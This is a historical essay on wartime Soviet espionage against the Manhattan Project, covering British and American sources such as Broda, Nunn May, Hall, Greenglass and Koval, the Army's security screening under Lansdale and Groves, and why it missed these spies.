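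Two other records weaken Watt's objection. *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* (Vassiliev, 2007) reproduces notes that Alexander Vassiliev took from KGB files in the 1990s. In late 1941 Moscow wanted to check a rumour about American scientists visiting London to discuss a new explosive, and told its London station to ask "Liszt", whom Vassiliev identifies as Cairncross. Liszt could not discover the purpose of the visit, a detail that someone inventing a master spy would probably have left out. The second record comes from Venona, the American effort, later joined by Britain, to decrypt wartime Soviet intelligence cables. The Wilson Center's *London KGB ▬ Moscow Center Cables* (2011) includes two messages from September 1941 that open with "Material from" and the cover name LIST. The codebreakers translated the name as "leaf" and never identified its owner, but Russians spell the composer's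 name the same way. Almost all the text is unrecoverable, so the cables support the existence of a busy source called Liszt but don't show that he sent atomic papers. Holloway's book, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, calls Cairncross "almost certainly" the source of the MAUD leak, which seems right.

### Broda and the American bulletins

MI5 knew much more about Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist, before he entered the British project. *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009) follows his case through MI5's files. Broda had led the Communist students in Berlin and spent ten days in prison there in 1934. He came to London in April 1938, and by July the police were reporting that he led a group of Austrian Communists there. Britain interned him in October 1939 and again in May 1940. The first time, the Nobel laureate Sir William Bragg wrote two letters for him, and the authorities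 released him although they still suspected he was dangerous.

In November 1941 Hans Halban, a refugee physicist from Paris, recruited Broda for the atomic work at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. When MI5 queried the appointment, the government department that employed the scientists replied that the research had two parts and that Broda would not work on the more secret one. This assurance soon became meaningless, because the Cavendish scientists talked freely about all their work, and Broda's field, the chemistry of uranium and plutonium, mattered to both reactors and bombs. Many of the staff on the less secret problems then left for Montreal. Michael Perrin, the deputy director of Tube Alloys, admitted in June 1943 that Broda was now "much more in touch with the more secret side". Perrin did not think he could warn Broda's supervisor, Lew Kowarski, because he was sure Kowarski would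 tell Broda within the hour. A year later the department resolved to avoid sending Broda overseas "at all costs" and kept him in Cambridge.

By then Broda had been a Soviet source for at least eighteen months. According to the files Vassiliev copied, the KGB's London station reported in December 1942 that Broda had, on his own initiative, written a detailed account of the British and American work. He had given it to Edith Tudor Hart, a photographer from Vienna who recruited for Soviet intelligence. On 24 January 1943 he met a Soviet officer at an Underground station, and they agreed to meet every two or three weeks. The Cavendish received American progress bulletins under the technical information exchange, and Broda could read them. In August 1943 the KGB called him its main source on atomic work in both Britain and the United States.

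The case against Broda is strong, although it never came to court. MI5 wrote in 1953 that it was sure he had spied but had no proof. The KGB notes are one man's copies, but they agree with what MI5 had learned separately. According to the notes, Broda spent his weekends at Tudor Hart's flat, and an MI5 officer watching her recorded in 1945 that the two were lovers and that she stressed his importance to the Communist Party. Because of the American bulletins, Broda is the clearest example of an ally losing American secrets on its own soil, although the US Army's limits on the exchange presumably narrowed what the bulletins contained.

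### A metals laboratory and an embassy

Melita Norwood was a secretary at the British Non-Ferrous Metals Research Association, which Dombey (2010), in *A review of Atomic*, describes as responsible for procuring uranium. On 15 September 1945 Fitin instructed the London station to tell a source called TINA that her documents on the atomic project were of great interest and a valuable contribution. She was not to discuss them with her husband. Some writers once thought TINA was Rudolf Peierls's Russian wife, Genia, but she was at Los Alamos that summer and TINA was in London. Norwood confessed in 1999 that she had spied for the Soviet Union while working for the association, and Dombey, a physicist, then identified her as TINA.

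Her identity is therefore fairly certain, but the value of her documents is harder to judge. Fitin sent his praise for his officers to pass on to her, so he may have meant it partly as encouragement. Papers from a metals laboratory could have helped Soviet engineers make uranium metal for reactors, but would not have explained how to design a bomb.

Donald Maclean, another of the Cambridge spies, was First Secretary at the British embassy in Washington. From 1947 he was also the British secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, which the Quebec Agreement had set up. These posts gave him access to atomic policy and uranium supply figures, but not weapon designs. Supply was sensitive because, as Holloway points out, the Soviet Union did not know in August 1945 where it would find enough uranium, while Groves was trying to keep the world's known deposits in Western hands.

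Decrypted cables leave little doubt that Maclean was a spy. According to the codebreakers' notes in the Wilson Center collection, Soviet officers in Washington sent Moscow the texts of British telegrams he had stolen in March 1945. There is much less evidence of what he passed on about the bomb. The Independent wrote that he, Cairncross, Fuchs and Alan Nunn May provided "a running commentary on the Manhattan Project". That probably exaggerates how much of the science a diplomat could follow, though he was well placed to report what the governments intended.

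### Nunn May in Montreal

The British physicist Alan Nunn May took his doctorate under James Chadwick at the Cavendish. MI5 first noticed him in February 1938, when an observer saw him at a meeting of a Communist faction in a pub. He joined Tube Alloys in the spring of 1942 and moved to the Montreal laboratory in January 1943 as a senior member of its nuclear physics division. Groves wrote in a March 1946 letter, reprinted by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that British intelligence had cleared him. As with Fuchs, the Americans had not investigated further.

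Nunn May gave several accounts of his recruitment. In his confession of February 1946 he said a man had called at his flat in Montreal about a year earlier and asked for information. In prison in 1949 he told an MI5 interrogator that someone had recruited him a few hours before he left England. Shortly before his death he told his step-granddaughter that his involvement had begun in 1942, when he read an American report about a possible German radioactive weapon and warned the Soviet Union through Communist Party contacts. He said the Russians then "booked" him as a source. Brown notes that this last version is much closer to the account of Igor Gouzenko, the Soviet embassy clerk whose defection exposed Nunn May. Gouzenko said Nunn May had served Soviet intelligence for years.

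According to an entry in Vassiliev's notebook, the KGB's London station learned in November 1942 that three young scientists, all secret Communists, were about to leave for Montreal. The station proposed to recruit one of them and give him instructions for a meeting in Canada. Nunn May left within weeks and may have been one of the three, but the entry doesn't name them, and he worked for Soviet military intelligence, a separate service. MI5 later suspected that Broda, his colleague at the Cavendish, had recruited him.

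Whatever happened in England, Soviet military intelligence seems to have made contact with him in Canada only around the beginning of 1945. By then he had finished his work in the United States, where he had made four visits to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago during 1944. The first, in January, was for a meeting between a group from Montreal and their American counterparts. In April he spent two weeks on a minor experiment at the Argonne site, where the laboratory kept its experimental reactors, and in late August he returned for a few days to discuss how to build and run them. From 25 September to 30 October he worked with American scientists in what Groves called "a highly secret and important new field". The field was probably the study of uranium-233, a fissile isotope that reactors can make from thorium.

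During 1945 Nunn May gave a Soviet officer, Lieutenant Angelov, a written report on atomic research and two uranium samples, about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium oxide in a glass tube and about a tenth of a milligram of uranium-233 on platinum foil. The Soviet officers in Ottawa thought the samples so important that one officer flew to Moscow with them. On 9 August, three days after Hiroshima, their chief cabled that, according to Nunn May, the New Mexico test had used plutonium, the bomb dropped on Japan had used uranium-235, and the magnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge was producing 400 grams of uranium-235 a day. Nunn May also briefly described the American navy's radio-triggered anti-aircraft shells, which had nothing to do with his work. He received at least $700 and two bottles of whisky, but insisted that he had not done it for gain. A British court sentenced him to ten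 years in prison.

### Limited access and limited loss

Margaret Gowing and Lorna Arnold, who wrote the official history of the British atomic programme, judged that Nunn May "had no contact with weapon information". Dombey quotes them with approval and calls the uranium samples useful but hardly of major importance. The Canadian Royal Commission that investigated the spy ring in 1946 similarly found that nobody in Canada could have revealed how to make an atomic bomb, because nobody there knew how.

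The staff of the Joint Committee were less reassured. Nunn May had said that his written report consisted mostly of material that had since been published or was about to be. But he had known far more than had been published even by 1951, and the staff thought it prudent to assume that he had told the Russians nearly everything of importance. His last confession supports them on the quantity, since he said that he had borrowed research reports from the Montreal library, many of them American, and lent them to his Soviet contact for copying. Montreal's theorists alone wrote eighty secret reports, which according to a later technical review covered most of the important aspects of modern reactor theory. Brown observes that if Nunn May handed those over, he gave Soviet engineers a great deal that they could not have read anywhere else.

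These judgements are compatible because they concern different secrets. In September 1945 John Cockcroft, who directed the Montreal laboratory, listed what Nunn May could have known. Nunn May knew the Canadian heavy-water reactor completely, had worked with the reactors at Chicago, and probably had a fair idea of the size, power and main difficulties of those at Hanford. He also knew which methods of separating plutonium the Montreal chemists preferred. This knowledge was valuable to a country that wanted to make plutonium. Cockcroft thought that Nunn May would probably also have guessed how the Americans used uranium-235 and plutonium in the weapons, but nothing on the list concerns implosion.

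This limit came from the division of work, which gave Montreal reactors and left weapons to Los Alamos, and from Groves's control over visits. Screening contributed nothing, because every check had failed. By October 1944 Nunn May had learned more at the Argonne than any other British physicist. Groves had no reason to suspect him but did not want any visitor to know so much, and in December he asked Chadwick to reconsider the arrangement. Chadwick interviewed Nunn May, his former student, and reported that he had picked up nothing about Hanford and was "exceptionally reliable and close-mouthed". In the spring of 1945 Groves still refused him another visit, planned to last a month. By his own account, Nunn May was already meeting a Soviet officer at the time. Groves's control over visits therefore kept an active spy from returning to the Argonne, even though Groves, Chadwick and MI5 all believed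 he was loyal.

Other members of the Canadian ring had even less to offer. Durnford Smith of the National Research Council told his Soviet contacts that he might be able to transfer to uranium work, but warned that the project chose its people very carefully. They decided to leave him where he was. The Soviets also pressed Israel Halperin, the mathematician whose address book contained Fuchs's name, for a sample of uranium-235. According to the ring's reports, he answered that it was absolutely impossible to get and refused to put anything in writing.

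Such limits work only if somebody enforces them. The department that employed Broda had also promised to keep him away from the most secret work, but nobody at the Cavendish kept him to one subject, and the subject changed when his colleagues left. Limits between laboratories also do little to protect what each laboratory holds. Nunn May could borrow what he liked from the Montreal library, and others there also had divided loyalties. When General de Gaulle visited Canada in July 1944, the French scientists in the project chose Jules Guéron to tell him about the bomb because Guéron was the only one of them who had not signed the British Official Secrets Act.

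### Pontecorvo

Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist who had studied under Enrico Fermi in Rome, joined the British project in January 1943 and soon moved to Montreal. He had worked in Paris, escaped to the United States in 1940 and found a job surveying oil wells in Oklahoma. Coldspur reports that he joined the French Communist Party in August 1939 and that FBI agents found Communist literature in his house in September 1942. The FBI wrote to the British security office in the United States on 2, 16 and 19 March 1943, but the office issued his clearance on 3 March and did not follow up. Although the doubts began with the Americans, the Manhattan District accepted Britain's assurance and let him join secret discussions in Chicago in January 1944.

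Pontecorvo helped design the Canadian heavy-water reactor at Chalk River and stayed there until 1949, when he moved to the British laboratory at Harwell. In the summer of 1950 he took his family on holiday to continental Europe. On 2 September they flew from Stockholm to Helsinki and disappeared. The British government soon told Parliament that it had no doubt he was in Russia.

Nobody has proved that Pontecorvo spied during the war. The Joint Committee's staff ranked him as the second most damaging of the atomic spies, after Fuchs, but on the assumption that everything he knew was now available to the Soviet Union. They called it speculation that he had been passing on reactor secrets since 1943. Coldspur treats his guilt as hardly in doubt, though the evidence it relies on includes an item of intelligence that is now lost. His party membership and his flight make wartime spying plausible,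 but a committed Communist could also have left in 1950 without having spied. Fermi thought Pontecorvo would help the Russians more through his general ability than through anything he had learned in the Canadian and British projects. If he did spy in Montreal, his access had much the same limits as Nunn May's.

### How far the allies were the weak point

There is considerable evidence that the allies were the weak point in the early years. Haynes calls 1941 to 1943 barren years for the KGB inside the American project, and says that most Soviet atomic espionage successes in that period were in England. Moscow learned about American progress from Broda's bulletins before the KGB had a productive source in an American laboratory.

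But the leak of the MAUD report, the first and most famous of these, does not fit the claim well. British scientists wrote the report for their own government before there was a joint programme. Britain gave it to the United States in the summer of 1941, and no American precaution could have kept it from Cairncross. A common standard for vetting scientists would also have done little to stop him or Maclean, who entered through the civil service and the diplomatic service. To stop them, Britain would have had to find the Soviet agents in its own government.

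The claim fits Broda and Nunn May better, since Britain employed them even though officials had evidence of their Communism. Broda leaked American information, and Nunn May leaked what he had learned in Chicago as well as in Montreal. None of the sources in this group worked at Los Alamos, but between them they could tell Moscow that a bomb was possible, how the Western effort was progressing and how to build a reactor.

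## How American staff were screened and whom the screening missed

Groves could rely on the British government's assurances about its scientists, but his own officers had to screen the Americans, and the Army admitted most of them in a hurry. At least five Americans spied for the Soviet Union from inside the project or one of its contractors without the Army finding out during the war.

### The check

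New employees filled in a questionnaire about their past and gave fingerprints, and investigators checked both against police, military and FBI records. People going to posts with access to secret information could expect a fuller inquiry. According to the Nuclear Museum, clearance often took several weeks, and investigators sometimes questioned relatives and former employers. The museum says the screening was meant to find criminal records and suspicious connections with Axis sympathisers.

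Army counterintelligence investigated some employees further after the routine check. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, it usually did so because the first check had raised a doubt or produced too little information. These employees were typically scientists and technicians who had recently come from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control. This was a sensible priority in a war against Germany, but it also meant that investigators had little reason to look further at an applicant born in Iowa or New York whose form was unremarkable.

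John Lansdale, a Cleveland trial lawyer who had joined Army intelligence in 1941, built this system. Lansdale (1987), in *Military Service*, recalls that the work began in February 1942, before the Army ran the project, when he went to Berkeley in civilian clothes. Posing as a lawyer with some research to finish, he spent about two weeks around the faculty club. A construction superintendent told him that the new cyclotron was for work on an explosive. Over lunch, a young scientist explained the problem of separating uranium isotopes. Lansdale concluded that he could easily have stolen the cyclotron's blueprints. He then came back in uniform and read extracts from his diary to the laboratory staff.

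After Groves took charge that September, Lansdale set up what he calls a "nameless adjunct" to military intelligence, with several hundred officers and agents in the Army's regional commands. They reported to him outside the normal chain of command and investigated people for clearances. Early in 1944 most of them moved into the Manhattan District as a special detachment, which grew to 148 officers and 161 enlisted men, about one for every 1,600 of the half million people who ever worked on the project. The ratio is crude, because many of those people were labourers who never saw a secret. But the detachment also had to trace leaks, follow suspects and guard leading scientists, so it could look closely at only a small fraction of the workforce.

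Groves admitted afterwards that some people had started work before their checks were finished. On 14 November 1946, shortly before the Atomic Energy Commission took over the project, he wrote to its chairman, David Lilienthal (letter printed in Wellerstein, 2012, *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*). Groves said he had knowingly cleared some people despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty", generally because the project needed what they knew. In other cases, "lack of time prevented our completely investigating certain persons", and damaging information emerged only after they had seen secret material. He saw no reason why the Commission could not now remove people in either group.

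Lilienthal replied that Groves had kept many of these people on long after Hiroshima, so he could hardly have thought them very dangerous. Groves answered that removing them took time. Wellerstein reads the exchange as each official trying to leave the responsibility with the other, which seems right, although Groves later testified that he had written to force Lilienthal to act. The letter is still good evidence about the screening, since Groves had nothing to gain by inventing a failure of his own. But it covers only people whom somebody had eventually found something against, so Lilienthal could not have used it to find an employee whose record looked clean. Wellerstein guesses that Groves was thinking of scientists such as Leo Szilard, Frank Oppenheimer and Philip Morrison.

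### The Army keeps the FBI out

The Army was in charge of the background checks, which drew partly on FBI files, although the Nuclear Museum credits the checks to the FBI. Under a general agreement of February 1942, the War Department investigated its own civilian employees and civilians under military control. Before the Army took over the bomb project, the FBI was nominally responsible for countering subversion there, but according to Lansdale nobody had told the FBI that the project existed.

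In April 1943 General Strong of Army intelligence met Edward Tamm, an assistant to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, and they settled how the Army and the FBI would divide security work on the project. According to a summary the FBI wrote in 1950, the War Department took complete responsibility for protecting the project, including clearance procedures and investigations, and the FBI would investigate people connected with it only when military intelligence specifically asked. The arrangement lasted as long as the Manhattan District did. When the FBI wrote the summary, it wanted to show that Fuchs had not been its responsibility, but Lansdale, who had no wish to excuse the FBI, describes the same division of work.

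Putting one organisation in charge had the advantage of limiting the number of people who knew about the bomb. Lansdale also had a low opinion of the FBI, though he admired some of its agents. He complained that it sent out unedited field reports that mixed solid information with hearsay and speculation, and left others to sort them. He had found the Army's own reports little better when he joined, because officers inferred disloyalty from rumour or liberal opinions. He treated membership of a Communist front organisation as a reason to investigate further, and party membership as a reason to refuse clearance.

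The agreement had a drawback, because the FBI had more information on American Communists than the Army did. Lansdale's office searched FBI files for the people it was investigating and had a direct channel to Tamm and to the head of the FBI's Communist desk. This worked well when the Army already had a name and a reason to ask, but less well for an employee nobody suspected, because the FBI had agreed not to open an inquiry into such a person unless asked.

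### Five Americans who were missed

Theodore Hall entered Harvard at sixteen, and his department recommended him when Los Alamos was looking for young physicists in late 1943. He arrived in January 1944, aged eighteen. A Soviet cable from November 1944, which American codebreakers read after the war, describes him as a former member of the Young Communist League. Screeners could easily have missed this, because an eighteen-year-old has a short record and student politics seldom left much trace in police files.

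Even a thorough check of Hall would have found only his opinions, because he was not yet a spy. In October 1944 he went to New York on leave and, with his Harvard friend Saville Sax, looked for a Soviet representative who would listen to him. He was a volunteer source, meaning that he offered secrets to a foreign service without being asked. By then he had been working on implosion for months. The Army later drafted him and had him continue his work at Los Alamos in uniform.

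Three others were already soldiers when they arrived. In 1943 the Army created the Special Engineer Detachment to supply the project with technically trained men, and searched its own ranks for them. David Greenglass, a machinist from New York, came to Los Alamos this way in August 1944 and worked in a shop that made parts for the implosion experiments. He and his wife, Ruth, had both belonged to the Young Communist League. His sister Ethel was married to Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a group of sources for the KGB. That November Ruth visited Greenglass in New Mexico and passed on Rosenberg's request for information.

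The Army had a second chance to catch Greenglass early in 1945, when it dismissed his brother-in-law, Rosenberg, from a job as a civilian inspector for the Signal Corps on evidence that he was a Communist. Greenglass was then working at Los Alamos. Nobody seems to have connected the two men, though both came under the War Department and no agreement with the FBI prevented it.

Oscar Seborer, another New Yorker, had studied electrical engineering before the Army took him in 1942. He served at Oak Ridge and moved to Los Alamos at the end of 1944. Several members of his family were Communists or close to the party, which an investigator could have learned by asking about them. Much less is known about his spying than about Hall's or Greenglass's, including when it began. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) cites an October 1948 message in which the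 KGB complained that three valuable wartime sources, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, no longer worked at Los Alamos.

George Koval was the only one of the five whom a Soviet service had trained before he entered the project. He was born in Sioux City, Iowa, to immigrants from the Russian Empire, and in 1932 the family moved to the Soviet Union, where he earned a degree in chemistry. Soviet military intelligence recruited him and sent him back to the United States in 1940. The U.S. Army drafted him in 1943, noticed his ability and sent him to study engineering at City College in New York. In 1944 it assigned him to the Special Engineer Detachment at Oak Ridge.

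There Koval monitored radiation, a job that took him from building to building while most workers stayed in one. In 1945 the Army moved him to Dayton, Ohio, where the project prepared polonium for the device that started the chain reaction in the bomb. He served under his own name throughout. People in Sioux City knew that his family had left, and the police there had arrested him in 1931 during a protest over poor relief. Of the five, his is the clearest case in which a check would have worked, because a single visit to his home town would very probably have turned up eight missing years and parents living in the Soviet Union.

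Russell McNutt, a civil engineer whom Julius Rosenberg recruited for the KGB, worked in the New York offices of Kellex, which designed the diffusion plant, and never went near a secret site. He came from a Kansas family known for its radical politics. The Army cleared contractors' employees as well as its own, but the contractors found and hired them, and a civil engineer in a Manhattan drawing office was unlikely to prompt a special inquiry. McNutt turned down a chance to move to Oak Ridge, where he could have learned more.

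All five were born in the United States, whereas the fuller checks typically concerned recent arrivals from Axis territory. Each also had a Communist connection, a radical family or, in Koval's case, a Soviet past, and somebody outside the project knew about it. The routine procedure was poorly suited to finding such things, because fingerprints identify only people whom the police have already recorded, and a questionnaire depends on the honesty of the person filling it in.

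### Berkeley

Army and FBI investigators caught some people, most famously at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. By early 1943 they knew that members of the Communist Party were passing information from the laboratory to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that in October 1942 a leading party member on the West Coast had advised a comrade who worked at the laboratory to keep his job so he could learn about the secret work.

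Steve Nelson, a senior Communist official in the area, was a central figure. In March 1943 a hidden microphone in his house picked up a conversation with Joseph Weinberg, a young physicist on the project. Weinberg agreed to supply information for the Soviet Union and described the work as he understood it. Lansdale credits the recording to the Army's West Coast counterintelligence chief, Boris Pash, while most historians credit the FBI, which was already watching Nelson. The recording came only weeks before Strong's meeting with Tamm, and the discovery that the Army and the FBI were investigating the same case may have been one reason for the agreement.

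The investigation was elaborate. Pash's men fitted suspects' telephones with an extra wire, so that the receiver worked as a microphone even when nobody was making a call. They listened around the clock from a switchboard in the basement of a rented house in Oakland. Once, agents followed several men who had been with Nelson and saw a street photographer take the group's picture. The men refused to buy it, so the agents bought it and used it to identify them as Communists working on the project.

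How much Weinberg gave away is uncertain. Lansdale calls what he did a clear criminal act for which Weinberg should have gone to prison. Klehr and Haynes write that the project excluded Weinberg before he learned any secrets. But he evidently knew enough to tell Nelson what the laboratory was trying to do, which was itself secret. He probably knew little about the design of a bomb, since Los Alamos was only just opening.

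The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could into harmless posts where officers could watch them. Lansdale remembers at least three. He explains that a trial would have exposed more secrets than it protected, and that he and Groves cared more about secrecy than punishment. Lansdale had already faced a similar problem with soldiers he suspected of disloyalty. A discharge would have rewarded them with a safe return to civilian life, so he persuaded the War Department to put them in separate units, one for Communist sympathisers and one for Nazi sympathisers.

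Two later Berkeley cases were less clear-cut. In August 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer told Pash that someone at the university had been acting as an intermediary between laboratory staff and the Soviets. He refused to name the man until Groves ordered him to, and then identified his friend Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature. The university dismissed Chevalier, though the National Counterintelligence Center thinks it unlikely that he ever passed on anything secret. In 1944 agents found that a senior scientist, almost certainly the chemist Martin Kamen, had met Soviet consular officials and discussed reactors, some chemistry and the newly arrived British scientists. The laboratory dismissed him at once, but Klehr and Haynes find no evidence that he took large amounts of information. Surveillance could detect a meeting with a Soviet official more easily than it could establish a person's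 intent.

### Hiskey and Adams

The chemist Clarence Hiskey had been active in Communist organisations as a student at Wisconsin. Klehr and Haynes reconstruct his case from FBI files and Russian documents. In 1941 a former teacher warned the FBI that Hiskey was a brilliant chemist and a Communist, but the FBI made only a cursory inquiry. Army investigators later interviewed his professors, who described him as "an out-and-out Red". He still got a post in the project's laboratory at Columbia University, where his superior, the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, had to tell him at least once to stop discussing his work with people who had no right to hear about it.

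The screening had therefore turned up the kind of evidence it was meant to find, but the project took Hiskey on anyway. He was probably already working for Soviet military intelligence. His contact was Arthur Adams, an officer who had entered the United States in 1938 on false Canadian papers and lived there without diplomatic cover. In October 1943 Hiskey moved to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on reactors and plutonium.

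In 1944 the Army received another tip that Hiskey was a Communist, and this time it had him followed. Investigators saw him meet a man they later identified as Adams. They searched Adams's hotel room in New York without a warrant and found notes suggesting that he knew about the project. Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army called him to active duty. The next day he met Adams, then flew to Cleveland to arrange for another project chemist, John Chapin, to take over as a contact. On the flight he told the passenger beside him, an undercover Army investigator, that capitalism had to go and that some people would lose their heads in the process.

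The Army sent Hiskey to a base in northern Canada. On the way, an agent searched his luggage and found seven pages of notes outlining the whole project, which Hiskey should have handed in when he left Chicago. The Army confiscated them, and Hiskey never reported the loss. Army officers believed they could prosecute or court-martial him for having the notes but feared a trial would draw attention to the project. Once Hiskey was gone, they passed the investigation of Adams to the FBI, which began watching him in late August.

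By then Adams had delivered a great deal of material. In June 1944 Moscow received a letter from him about the American programme, with about 1,000 pages of documents on film and samples of uranium and beryllium. In August the head of Soviet military intelligence forwarded another 3,869 pages from him to the official overseeing the Soviet bomb. Klehr and Haynes identify Hiskey as the source whom Russian accounts call "Kemp". Their argument is persuasive because a Soviet message of 1948 describes Kemp as publicly exposed, as Hiskey had been by then. But they acknowledge that some of the material may have come from someone else. Adams stayed at a Chicago hotel at least eight times between December 1942 and September 1943, before Hiskey moved to the city, and if Adams had another source there, nobody ever found that person.

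The FBI followed Adams for over a year. In October 1944 its agents broke into his room and found notes that mentioned the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. In February 1945 he slipped away and reached Portland, Oregon, but turned back when he realised that agents were still following him. The Army did not want him to leave the country or stand trial, since either could expose the bomb. The FBI prepared lesser charges over his immigration and draft papers, to use only if he tried to leave. In January 1946 he disappeared again, and he eventually reached Moscow.

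After Hiroshima, officials no longer had to avoid a trial to keep the bomb's existence secret, but the most damaging evidence came from illegal searches, and a court would not have admitted it. Chapin admitted in 1946 that Hiskey and Adams had asked him to spy, but he had changed his story and said that he had refused. Hiskey declined to answer questions. The Justice Department concluded that October that it could not get a conviction. Klehr and Haynes add that officials had worried about upsetting relations with the Soviet Union while it was an ally. Weinberg was not charged with espionage either. The government later tried him for perjury, and a jury acquitted him.

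### What the investigators could detect

Each of these discoveries depended on a known Communist, a Soviet contact already under suspicion, or a person who came forward with a warning. Surveillance of Nelson led to Weinberg. A tip about Hiskey's politics led investigators to Adams, and watching Adams led the FBI to Chapin. None of the cases seems to have begun with a routine clearance form. These methods worked best in Berkeley, where Communists were well organised and party officials met project scientists in person.

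The screening worked badly on anyone who kept away from people already under suspicion. Greenglass's first request came from his own wife, and Hall arranged his first contact in New York, far from the guards and censors at Los Alamos. Koval's Soviet superiors had good reason to keep him away from the American Communist Party. Hiskey, unlike these men, was indiscreet, but he still passed information to Adams for months, and possibly years, after the first warning about him.

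According to the Manhattan District's own history, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, security agents handled at least 1,500 cases in which secret information had reached unauthorised people, more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion, about 100 suspected espionage cases and about 200 suspected sabotage cases. They also took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling secret documents. The National Counterintelligence Center writes of about a hundred "instances" of espionage, but the original figure is for suspected cases, and an investigation could end with an innocent explanation.

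Many of the suspected leaks had innocent explanations. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* describes several cases from the same history. A religious pamphlet contrasting the power of the atom with that of the Holy Spirit turned out to have prompted a patent engineer's curiosity about uranium-235 and a number of worrying sermons. Other cases were real lapses. An engineer carrying a highly secret file to Oak Ridge lost his job after he stopped at Pennsylvania Station in New York to telephone his wife and left the file behind. A secretary at Oak Ridge lost hers after she wrote to her uncle that the plant's product would soon end the war, then dropped the letter on a bus.

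The totals measure how hard the investigators worked and how much careless talk they found, but they are no guide to how many spies remained. The Army's historians made the mistake of thinking they were. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) brought to light a page of the official history. In it, the historians recorded their belief that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. They praised agents who had posed as electricians, gamblers and exterminators, and one who had worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. Work on the history began in 1944, the year Hall, Greenglass, Seborer and Fuchs all arrived at Los Alamos.

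### Whether the need for talent left a choice

Groves argued in his defence that the war left him no time to be more selective. He recalled that all security decisions, including clearances, had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". Project leaders' policy was to weigh the risk a person posed against what that person could contribute. The argument deserves to be taken seriously because they believed that Germany might get the bomb first, and they thought a slower programme was more dangerous than a physicist whose loyalty was in doubt.

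Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, had offered a different reason for taking in scientists who might be security risks. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a letter in which Bush overrode a Navy veto on such scientists. He argued that so much speculation about atomic energy was already in print that it might be safer to bring them inside, under observation and an oath of secrecy, than to leave them free to talk. If the work became promising, he was inclined to "take in and put under thorough control practically every physicist in the country". This makes sense for scientists who might gossip or publish, but it would have given anyone who wanted to help the Soviet Union better secrets to pass on.

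Oppenheimer is the best example in Groves's favour. When Groves chose him to direct Los Alamos in February 1943, Oppenheimer had been working on the bomb since late 1941 on an interim clearance. His wife, his brother and his sister-in-law had been Communists, and he had given money to Communist causes until the spring of 1942. In June 1943 Pash reported that he might still be connected with the party. Pash listed replacing him as one option, but recommended that Groves and Strong call him to Washington, tell him that the government knew of his Communist affiliations, and warn him that it would tolerate no leaks. Lansdale writes that he would ordinarily have refused clearance to someone with that record, but he interviewed Oppenheimer at length, spoke several times to his wife, and concluded that both were loyal and that Oppenheimer would let nothing endanger his place in history. Groves ordered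 the clearance in July, calling Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project".

In Oppenheimer's case, the talent argument worked as its supporters intended. Groves knew the risk, had looked for another director and kept Oppenheimer under observation. Lansdale never regretted the decision, and the KGB files that have since come to light record attempts to recruit Oppenheimer but no success.

The argument is much weaker for Hiskey. He was an able chemist, and the project was short of chemists, so hiring him in spite of his politics was at least a deliberate choice. But the Army had stronger warnings about him than it acted on, and it moved him to a more sensitive laboratory before it began to watch him closely. When it became alarmed in 1944, it sent him to the Arctic within days, which suggests the work could go on without him. The laboratory also let Weinberg go, though he too was gifted.

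Hall had exceptional talent, and Los Alamos badly needed young physicists. But nobody in charge seems to have known about his politics, so his hiring can't be defended as a judgment that his talent outweighed them. If they had known, they might reasonably have taken him anyway, as the British had taken Fuchs, or picked another promising student.

The need for scarce talent explains the other cases even less well. Good machinists were scarce in wartime, but the Army had many more of them than theoretical physicists, and it could have replaced Greenglass. Seborer, Koval and McNutt, who worked at Kellex, could probably have been replaced too. These men were helped mainly by the pace of recruitment, which Groves acknowledged in his letter to Lilienthal. About 300 men could not have checked every soldier in the Special Engineer Detachment as carefully as Lansdale checked Oppenheimer. Checking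 only those going to Los Alamos, or to jobs like Koval's that crossed the usual boundaries, would have been a far smaller task. The Army brought Greenglass, Seborer and Koval in through the draft while also using it to move suspected Communists out of its laboratories.

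## What left Los Alamos and what it was worth to the Soviet bomb

By the end of 1944, four Soviet sources were working at Los Alamos: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer. The laboratory had guards to keep strangers out and censors to catch careless talk, but they could do little to stop a staff member from passing on secrets learned at work during a day off.

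### Talk inside the fence

Oppenheimer had won the scientists at Los Alamos the freedom to talk across group boundaries, over Groves's objections. In 1950 the FBI asked Fuchs's former colleagues what he had been able to learn there. Hans Bethe, who had run the theoretical division, said Fuchs knew as much restricted information as anyone and hardly needed to ask questions to find out what was going on. Victor Weisskopf thought Fuchs's work had put him in a position to know everything at the laboratory. George Placzek, a Czech physicist who had come over with the British, said Fuchs had no need to steal or borrow documents because he could make a few notes, or simply remember the formulas, and write them out later. All three men had some reason to say that Fuchs had not tricked secrets out of them. But their accounts agree, and they help explain why nobody noticed anything. Fuchs had little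 need to ask about other people's work or walk off with papers, which is the behavior a security officer looks for.

The project gained from the same openness. Oppenheimer told the FBI that Fuchs had once presented a paper that showed the laboratory's leaders they had been approaching a problem the wrong way. Free discussion was meant to produce such corrections. If Groves had confined Fuchs to his own calculations, Fuchs would have been less useful to both Moscow and Los Alamos.

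Hall was nineteen and much more junior, but he too learned about things far from his own work. On 26 May 1945 the KGB's New York station sent Moscow a summary of his material, which listed eight of the project's sites and described methods of separating uranium isotopes. In April Moscow had told the station that a report from Fuchs contained the first information it had received from New York about electromagnetic separation, one of the main processes at Oak Ridge. Neither man was working on isotope separation at Los Alamos. Relaxing compartmentalisation there had therefore exposed some of the secrets of sites that kept to it, such as Oak Ridge, where many workers did not know what their own plant was for.

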